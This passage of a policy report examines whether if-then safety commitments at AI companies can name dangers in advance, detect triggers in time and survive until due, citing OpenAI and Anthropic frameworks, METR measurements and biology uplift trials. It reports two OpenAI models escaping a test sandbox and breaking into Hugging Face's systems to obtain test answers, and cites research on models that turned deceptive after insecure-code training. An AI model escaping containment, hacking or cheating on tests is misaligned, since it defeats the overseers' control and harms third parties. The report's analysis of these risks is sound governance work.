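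Naming dangers in advance can fail when the mechanism of harm is discovered only later. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans before Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that they release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. If manufacturers had promised at the outset to withhold any refrigerant that proved poisonous or flammable, the common CFCs would have passed, because they are neither. By the time Molina and Rowland found the danger, there was an industry to defend, and honest scientific doubts became mixed up with self-interested ones. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

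Societies also struggle when the harm depends mainly on how people respond. Drivers who buy more efficient cars drive further, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. The effect of smartphones on road safety, or on adolescents' social lives, depends on how people use them. Controlling the device may then be pointless, and rules on how people use it are intrusive and hard to enforce.

Finally, some technologies are hard to control because one name covers many different activities. Legislators who tried to ban cloning defined it so clumsily that researchers easily got around the ban. In 2016, Parson included artificial intelligence among these technologies.

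### Which AI dangers fit a trigger

Parson wrote before if-then commitments existed, so how his scheme applies to them has to be inferred. Judged by that scheme, the commitments do at least one thing well. Their triggers replace "AI", a term far too broad to regulate, with a particular capability that a particular model either has or lacks.

AI help with biological weapons fits a trigger well. The technology is new, but people have long known that pathogens kill and that lack of expertise is one of the things that keeps malicious people from making weapons. Control is also fairly strong, as long as a few companies hold the capable models and keep their weights secure. Attacks on computer systems fit nearly as well. Criminals exploited software flaws long before AI could help them, so policy writers can describe such attacks in some detail.

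Dangers that arise while a company is developing a model look more like those of the DNA experiments, except that most of the work is private and commercial, so governments can't control it by withholding grants. These dangers may therefore be as poorly understood as those in the DNA case and much harder to control.

AI has newly discovered mechanisms of its own. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in apparently unrelated settings. A company with a careful trigger for skill at writing harmful code could still have failed to expect this behavior.

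Harm that builds up through ordinary use fits worst of all. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the reason unusually clear, because it lists five criteria that a danger must meet before the company gives it a trigger:

- There is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
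- The harm could not have come about in the same way with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm is immediate once it happens, or there is no feasible remedy for it.

These are sensible criteria for deciding when to stop a project, but they exclude most unknown dangers, since nobody can trace the causal path of a danger they haven't discovered. They also favour sudden harms over gradual ones, because a gradual harm usually looks correctable at the beginning, when someone has to decide whether it deserves a trigger. The car's effect on cities would have failed the last criterion in 1905 and might well have met it by 1963. Such harms become irremediable through entrenchment, so the criterion tends to leave out the slow cases that worried Collingridge.

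OpenAI's first policy, for example, had triggers for persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, but the 2025 version removed them. The company said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It would rely instead on rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the policy, agreed that much of the response had to come from society but argued that the company should still track the danger.

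OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet Californian and European requirements, again lists harmful manipulation. It defines capability levels for cyberattacks and weapons but not for manipulation, and it describes the company's approach to manipulation as "exploratory". It suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is probably right, because a laboratory can measure whether a model changes one person's mind in an afternoon, but that reveals little about how several years of such conversations affect an electorate.

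People sometimes foresee social harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay credits researchers with showing early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions would discriminate against minorities, and with limiting the damage. They published evidence and proposed remedies without any agreed trigger. The essay also describes predictions that proved too simple, including that personalised feeds would inevitably shut people in "filter bubbles" and that synthetic content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. A company that had committed to stop work based on those forecasts would have had reason to regret it.

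### What Karnofsky concedes

For gradual harms, Karnofsky suggests "noticing and reacting" instead of an if-then commitment. This may be the only practical course, but it follows the usual pattern of late control, in which people learn about a harm by living with it. An if-then commitment does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma for these harms. A government could tie its response to a measured social harm, as Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint would allow, but the public might already depend on the product by the time the harm was measured.

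He replies that securing model weights would help against many unforeseen dangers, but it would help only against those that involve theft. It would do nothing about harm caused by paying customers, or by a model acting on its own inside the company that made it. An if-then commitment also makes the strongest security compulsory only when a model approaches a listed danger, and an unlisted danger might arrive first, while the weights were still poorly protected. If security is valuable against unknown dangers, that is a reason to have it before any trigger is reached.

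Parson suggests another way to reduce ignorance, by making speculation a respectable part of risk assessment. Experts would ask how people might want to use a new capability and sketch the routes to harm. They wouldn't have to prove these routes, but they would say how unsure they were. He also wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn. Similarly, OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it will revise its list when it learns significant new information. The first version of the framework went further and described a process for finding "unknown unknowns". Someone still has to discover a danger, but such a process can shorten the time between discovering it and writing a trigger.

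### Whether a trigger is a demand for proof

Industries have often used missing evidence as a reason to do nothing. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell compare three similar statements. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that there should be no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In a 1990 paper, Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The third statement comes from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. The resemblance shows that anyone who wants a delay can use this argument, but it doesn't prove that the members of Congress were wrong, because sometimes the evidence really is thin.

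A trigger is also a demand for evidence. Development can continue until someone shows that a model has a certain capability or is close to having it. The important difference from the tobacco case is that a trigger defines beforehand what evidence would be enough. A company that has published its threshold can still dispute a result, but it can no longer demand unspecified proof and keep raising the standard.

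This protection covers only the dangers on the list. For other dangers the old demand remains, and may grow stronger, because a company can point out that its model has passed all the agreed tests. Casper and colleagues warn that evidence tends to favour harms that are easy to measure and that have happened before. They mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine flights without disaster helped engineers discount the warnings before the tenth launch. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable makes the bias towards easily measured harms part of its policy. A company could hardly do otherwise, since a trigger that nobody can measure would be useless.

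Kolt and colleagues add that when failures spread from one connected system to the next, the losses from waiting can multiply, while those from acting early usually just add up. In such cases they recommend acting on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening a safety standard when a red team's interim results show a dangerous capability. A trigger with a buffer does much the same, but with more false alarms. Kolt and colleagues also doubt that detailed rules can anticipate every contingency, and see advantages in open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion. Such standards would help with dangers nobody has foreseen, but a standard loose enough to cover them gives a company more room to deny that it applies.

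Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone requirements to register models, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers, because these requirements produce the missing understanding. An if-then commitment contains both kinds of rule, since developers must test from the start but must stop only if the tests find something. However, the tests cover only the listed dangers, whereas incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal problems that no one was looking for.

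### Conditions from 2020

One way to judge how well people can name dangers in advance is to check what became of old conditions. A short post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, tries this with conditions that someone might have written in 2020. AI companies would pause if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or displayed some agency, meaning the ability to pursue a task through a series of its own actions. The post says that models have now done, or nearly done, all of these things, though it concedes in a footnote that one result technically fell short. It concludes that companies should act as if they had made the commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what to do.

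This is a weak test of foresight, because the conditions are imaginary and their author already knew what AI models had gone on to do.

The exercise is more useful as a test of how well conditions hold up over time. "Some degree of agency" might have sounded alarming in 2020, but it now describes ordinary commercial products. People may have got used to something they should have feared, like the post's frog in slowly heated water, or they may have learned from experience that a little agency was less dangerous than it had sounded. We can't tell which is right just from a model having met the condition. If companies had signed this list, they would have had to stop work over a capability that many people now pay for, and they would have had a decent argument for rewriting the list.

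Real conditions from 2023 are a fairer test because they were written before anyone knew the results. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of OpenAI's framework dates from that year, and in August 2026 the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the "Critical" thresholds. So within three years, a danger the company had named in advance was close enough to matter. But the record is mixed, because OpenAI had meanwhile dropped persuasion and demoted nuclear weapons to a research topic.

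### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did this to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had just released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but had not yet released the other. OpenAI said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

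The 2025 framework, the policy then in force, had a trigger for this sort of ability. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 in that class. OpenAI had also foreseen something close to the event by April 2025. The framework warns that models able to work alone for long periods might get past the company's own sandboxing and monitoring, and so undermine its ability to control every other risk.

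The safeguards attached to the danger were less clear. At the High level, OpenAI promised protection against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment". A commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered this protection. The abilities most relevant to an escape (acting alone over long periods and undermining safeguards) were only "Research Categories", which the company would study further but had not given their own thresholds. The companion *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include evading a developer's controls and autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. But it calls most of its loss-of-control levels exploratory, and it covers models used only inside the company "in some cases".

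This wording had already caused a dispute. In February 2026, according to Nolan, critics said that OpenAI had skipped the required protection for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The company answered that the requirement applied only to models that combined hacking skill with long-range autonomy, which that model had not shown. That answer would be much harder to give for the July models, which reportedly operated on their own for days. Whether a test counts as a large-scale internal deployment is still debatable. The framework uses tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and in this case the harm began during one.

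The higher trigger, "Critical", requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several outside experts told Nolan that the July models appeared to qualify. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought they did on a plain reading, but noted that the phrase about severity left room for argument. That phrase applies only to the first criterion. The second seems closer to what happened, though a company could still dispute whether the attack was novel or the target well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models had met the standard.

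On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a different model, Astra, was the first it was designating as Critical, which implies that neither of the July models had received the designation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI based its decision on evaluations and other evidence about what Astra could do with the right tools and access. The company could thus apply the same few lines of text to Astra, but they were too loose for outsiders to establish whether they applied to models that had already broken into another company.

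## Whether a trigger can be detected in time

The argument over whether OpenAI's July models had met the "Critical" trigger began after the models had broken into another company. A warning test is supposed to settle that question earlier, while the developer still has time to build safeguards.

Nobody can directly test for a danger such as someone one day using a model to kill thousands of people, so developers infer it from other evidence. Someone first chooses a trigger, which is a capability a model would need in order to cause the harm. Researchers then design a test for that capability that is cheaper and safer than watching people use it for real. Finally, someone reads the results and decides whether the trigger is near. Each step loses some information, and the models keep improving while people work through the steps.

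### From the danger to the trigger

Some older industries skip the first step and set limits on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of a harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might state that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to do a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

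The triggers in company policies are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how likely it is to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are more principled, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. As a compromise, they recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the paths by which a model could lead to harm, and use these to work out the capability at which the risk would become too high. That capability would be the trigger, and the company would rely mainly on it in practice.

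Defining the trigger by a model's capabilities makes it measurable, but the risk also depends on the world outside the model, such as the controls on synthetic DNA. The trigger stays the same when those conditions change. Models can also do harm without reaching the trigger. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that attackers could combine several models that are each safe alone, and that people can make a model more capable after its release by giving it tools or more computing time.

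An even cruder measure is the amount of computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but useful as a first filter. Its advantage is that a company knows the figure before training starts. The company can't test a capability until it has at least a partly trained model, and it may not learn how much harm the model does until long after release. The earliest measures are the least informative, which is Collingridge's information problem on a small scale.

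Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives five criteria for a good trigger:

- A model with the capability would, if widely deployed without safeguards, plausibly add to the risks that society already faces.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
- Without them, there is a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.
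- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

He applies these to six candidates, from helping a novice make a weapon to automating AI research. The second criterion is there because a company can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as a risk seems at all plausible, without an if-then commitment. The fifth keeps the list short. Both are reasonable, but together they select dangers that may arrive soon and whose safeguards take a long time to build. So the warning tests have to give the most notice when time is probably shortest.

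### From the trigger to the test

Company triggers have often been too vague to test directly. Karnofsky quotes phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which two testers could interpret very differently. He proposes pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could run within a year or so and use for important decisions. For the weapons trigger, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

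A limit eval is expensive, so most of the time developers would use cheaper tests of skills the model would need to pass the limit eval. As with the question-and-answer tests of 2024, developers learn much from these only when the model does badly. Even a model that passed the limit eval might not increase real-world risk, but Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume there is a strong possibility that it does, because they would have no harder test to give it.

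In December 2024, Karnofsky could still describe the easy tests as reassuring because models did badly enough on them, but newer results are less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices working on biology problems at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. Novices with the models often came close to human experts or beat them, though the two groups of novices scored similarly on one long-form virology test. A developer with results like these can't conclude that its model is far from the trigger, and has to find out whether the advantage carries over to a laboratory.

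### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve, but not how or with which materials.

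The tasks represented building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first did an exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Only four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, although chance could explain the difference. On the DNA task, the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Still, people with AI tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share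 of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

This looks reassuring, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few finished in either group that a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis of all the tasks pooled together, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

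A rough calculation shows why a developer would find this hard to use. Karnofsky's illustrative trigger was a chance of success above 10 percent. Suppose, quite unrealistically, that the three core tasks were all it took to make a weapon. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing them by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 percent by these figures gives about 9 percent, with a plausible range of 5 to 16 percent. Even under this generous assumption, the trial couldn't have shown whether the models exceeded the 10 percent threshold.

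The trial may overstate or understate what a novice could do with a model's help. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises, so their work was easier than making a weapon. But they had eight weeks, while Karnofsky's novice had six months, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. More practised users or later models might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

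The trial's results also came late. The trial included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, the first of which came out in May 2025, but the results didn't appear until February 2026, months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. A company running such a trial itself would see the data sooner, but it would still have to wait weeks for cells to grow. More realistic tests take longer, so good evidence about one model tends to arrive when people are already using the next.

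### How much notice a margin gives

Developers can allow for this delay by putting the warning well below the trigger. How far below depends on how fast the models improve.

Suppose the capability can be measured as a number that doubles every T months, and the warning sounds when a model is a factor of b below the trigger. The capability then has to double log₂(b) times to get there, so the developer has

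notice = T × log₂(b)

If T is 4 months and b is 4, the margin is two doublings, or 8 months. If the safeguards take 18 months to build, b has to be 2^(18/4), or about 23. Large margins add less time than one might expect, because each doubling of the margin adds only T months.

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days (4.3 months) since 2023, and every 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019. The table shows what each rate would mean for the developer, along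 with a rate twice as fast as the recent trend.

| Doubling time | Notice from a margin of 4 | Margin needed for 18 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (trend since 2019) | 12.9 months | 7 |
| 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | 8.6 months | 18 |
| 2.15 months (twice as fast) | 4.3 months | about 330 |

The last row is hypothetical, but there is some reason to take it seriously. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress at twice the rate halved the doubling time, a margin that had looked adequate would give half the notice. This is a particular problem for the trigger about automating AI research, because a model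 approaching that threshold would also be speeding up progress towards it.

The time horizon suits that trigger better than most others because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They don't measure whether a novice can grow a virus. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, so the doubling time is at best a guess for biology. The formula itself may not fit biology, because a novice's chance of success can't keep doubling, and nobody has shown that raising it from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as raising it from 4 to 8.

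Even for software, equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete needn't be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A warning in the 2-to-30-minute range would probably give less notice than the formula predicts.

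The measurements may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym, found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured margin of 4 could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2, and 8.6 months' notice could be anywhere from 3 to 14. Much of this error cancels out if the company defines its trigger on the same scale, because the warning and the trigger are then wrong by the same factor. It doesn't cancel if the trigger is a real-world ability.

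These problems combined in early 2026. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Based on the trend since 2023, a company that had set its warning at five hours and its trigger at 12 would have expected more than five months' notice, but it would have had two and a half.

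Perhaps it would have had more, because the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. METR had too few long tasks left that the best models failed, and since May 2026 its page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Testers need harder tasks, which take longer to write and longer for human experts to attempt.

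A wide margin avoids the part of the scale where measurement breaks down, but the warning would then apply to models that seem quite harmless. To get 18 months' notice of a 16-hour horizon at the recent rate of growth, a company would have to set the warning at about 53 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was well past that, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Such an early warning might be acceptable if the company only had to start building safeguards, but it would be much harder to defend if the company had to stop training.

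Some critics think the charts make AI look more capable than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If real ability followed the same curve but lagged by a factor of 33, it would reach a given task length about 22 months later. This agrees with the biology results, where a large advantage on computer-based tasks shrank to a small and uncertain one in the laboratory. A test that overstates real ability gives unplanned extra warning. A developer could rely on that warning only if it knew the size of the gap, and Naam finds that the gap is changing.

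### Acting without proof

If tests can't show whether a model has reached the trigger, a company can apply the safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required those safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold, or that the company had not yet established was sufficiently far below one. The threshold in this case concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the day of the release, cites a TIME report that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

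Under this rule, the product can no longer go ahead with only the ordinary safeguards after an inconclusive test. Kasirzadeh had recommended something similar in 2024, with larger safety margins and more of the burden of proof on developers, at least until better tests exist.

The safeguards were ready in time mainly because Anthropic acted on a guess about its next model instead of waiting for a test to show they were needed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing them when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had judged not to need them. By the release of Opus 4, it had more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow class of weapons advice. One of the controls limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need a long time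 to copy the model's weights.

A company that adopts protections before it knows whether a model has crossed the threshold risks false alarms. In May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that the new protections might occasionally block legitimate questions, and said that it might remove or adjust them if it found that the model was below the threshold. Nine months later, the trial by Hong and colleagues could not settle whether the protections had been necessary. To withdraw such a precaution, a company needs the same proof of safety that it lacked when adopting it.

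How much this matters depends on what the response costs. In the invented example earlier in the report, a response cost 40 units and tests raised a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases. With a rule that always worked, the expected cost was 13.2. If the company acted on every doubt and false alarms rose to 50 percent of harmless cases, the expected cost would be 2 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 26. Above 62.5 percent, the rule would be worse than restricting the technology at the start or waiting. But if the response cost only 5 units, a company could respond in every case for an expected cost of 7.

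Filters on a narrow class of questions cause relatively little disruption, at least for most customers, while a halt to training causes much more. Acting on doubt is therefore a good answer for the safeguards that Anthropic adopted in 2025, but a weaker one for the delay that gives an if-then commitment its force. Karnofsky's second criterion also implies that triggers are most needed for dangers whose safeguards are difficult to put in place.

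A company that responds whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the line also has a reason to change the trigger. As models get better, fewer of them will be clearly below any fixed line, until every new release sets off the response. The company can make cheap safeguards permanent and forget about the condition, but if the safeguards are expensive, people inside the company will argue that the line was too low. They may be right, because the first lines were guesses. But Kasirzadeh warns that thresholds without a rigorous justification are open to manipulation, for example by someone who argues for a higher death threshold so that a system falls into a lower risk class. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company raised the line to correct a mistake or to avoid the expense of the safeguards.

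The evidence for such a decision may also be confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an unusually well-informed outside review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it showed overall.

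Anthropic has since had to make the same kind of judgement about a higher threshold for biological weapons. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

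He doubts the main assumption behind the lead-time calculation, that capability grows steadily. If a new model is suddenly better by a factor of s, the remaining notice is T × log₂(b/s), and a jump as large as the margin leaves none. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, taken at face value, was a factor of 2.4, enough to use up more than half of the notice that a margin of 4 provides. The approximate continuity that Shah and colleagues rely on makes very large jumps less likely, but it applies to general capability. A particular skill could still appear suddenly when a model gains the last of several abilities that the skill requires.

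The higher threshold is probably also harder to test. Biologists already know how to produce a virus, so Hong and colleagues could break the process into tasks and compare novices with and without help. Nobody has a list of steps for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. A wider margin would help only if researchers could say what a model halfway to such a weapon would be able to do. Otherwise the safeguards have to be ready before a test shows they are needed, as they were for Opus 4, and the company has to pay for them based on a forecast.

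## Whether the promised response survives until it is due

The last premise of the argument is that whoever made the promise will stop work when the time comes if the safeguards aren't ready. Stopping is a much larger expense than paying for safeguards based on a forecast. In the worked example, k was the chance that the promise would be kept. With d at 0.7, cutting k from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the rule's saving from 10.2 units to 2.5.

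### Time inconsistency

Economists call this difficulty time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977 in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using a flood plain as one of their examples. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and the government saves its money. But if they build a town there anyway, the government does better to put up the dams. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

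This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the best rule to announce may not be the best one to keep when the time comes. The government may have been honest and its aims may be unchanged, but it faces different choices now that the houses are there. Kydland and Prescott were writing about economic policy, so applying their idea to AI companies is a reconstruction, but houses on a flood plain illustrate entrenchment fairly well.

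A sincere company could end up in the same position. In the worked example's invented units, suppose announcing a commitment earns the company 12 in goodwill from customers, recruits and regulators. It sees a 0.2 chance of having to respond, at a cost of 40, so its expected cost is 8, and it makes the promise sincerely. Then the danger turns out to be real. Carrying on would cause 150 units of harm, of which the company would bear a tenth, or 15, and other people the rest. Breaking the promise would cost it another 10 in lost reputation, so carrying on would cost it 25 in total, compared with 40 for responding. If entrenchment has raised the cost of responding to 100, carrying on would cost it 75 less.

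A company that cared about other people would count more than its own share of the harm. In this example, it would have to count a fifth of the 150 for keeping the promise to be as attractive as breaking it, and three-fifths once the response cost 100. If it counts less than that, someone has to make breaking the promise worse for it.

The kind of commitment a company has made therefore matters. A plan describes what someone intends to do, and they can change it freely. Someone who makes a promise invites other people to rely on it, and loses their trust by breaking it. A binding rule is one that somebody else can enforce, or that its author has given up the power to change. Companies use the word "commitment" for all three. Most scaling policies are promises that the company can amend. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose amendments, and the board approves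 them after consulting a separate trust.

Some amendments are sensible. A company that learns a safeguard doesn't work should drop it, and anyone who had known this at the start would have written the rule differently. A change is more suspect when it responds to something everyone expected from the beginning, such as competition.

### Anthropic's duty to stop

Anthropic has the longest record of amendments, and it has published every version. The duty to stop if the safeguards aren't ready is worth following through all of them.

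In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed in bold type to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could build models faster than it could follow the matching safety procedures. It also committed to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level.

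Anthropic promised that if a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, staff would stop training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, they would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until the company had defined the next level of safeguards and put that level's security measures in place. For a model that had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

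Under the first version, Anthropic would also measure the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI, because otherwise each company could use the others as an excuse. In a footnote, it described this as a way to avoid a "race to the bottom". The company could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

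Anthropic fell slightly short of this policy in its first year. According to its log of changes, it finished one round of tests three days late, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that neither lapse had put anyone at much risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The next version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. Both changes look like honest attempts to learn from the first year, though they also made the policy easier to comply with.

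Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the duty to stop but put other steps before it. If a model needed stricter safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the safety officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those proved inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the stricter standard. Anthropic expected to need these restrictions only rarely. In the governance section, it replaced its promise about finances with a promise to write and rehearse procedures for a pause.

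A footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reversed the position on rivals. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

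Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both repeated the commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, narrowed the stricter standard under which the company released Claude Opus 4 about a week later. The standard had already excused Anthropic from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider, defined as someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's protections, which a handful of employees could do little to increase. That may well be right, but a company that can edit the safeguards days before they fall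 due has an easier way to keep its promise than delaying a release.

### What version 3 changed

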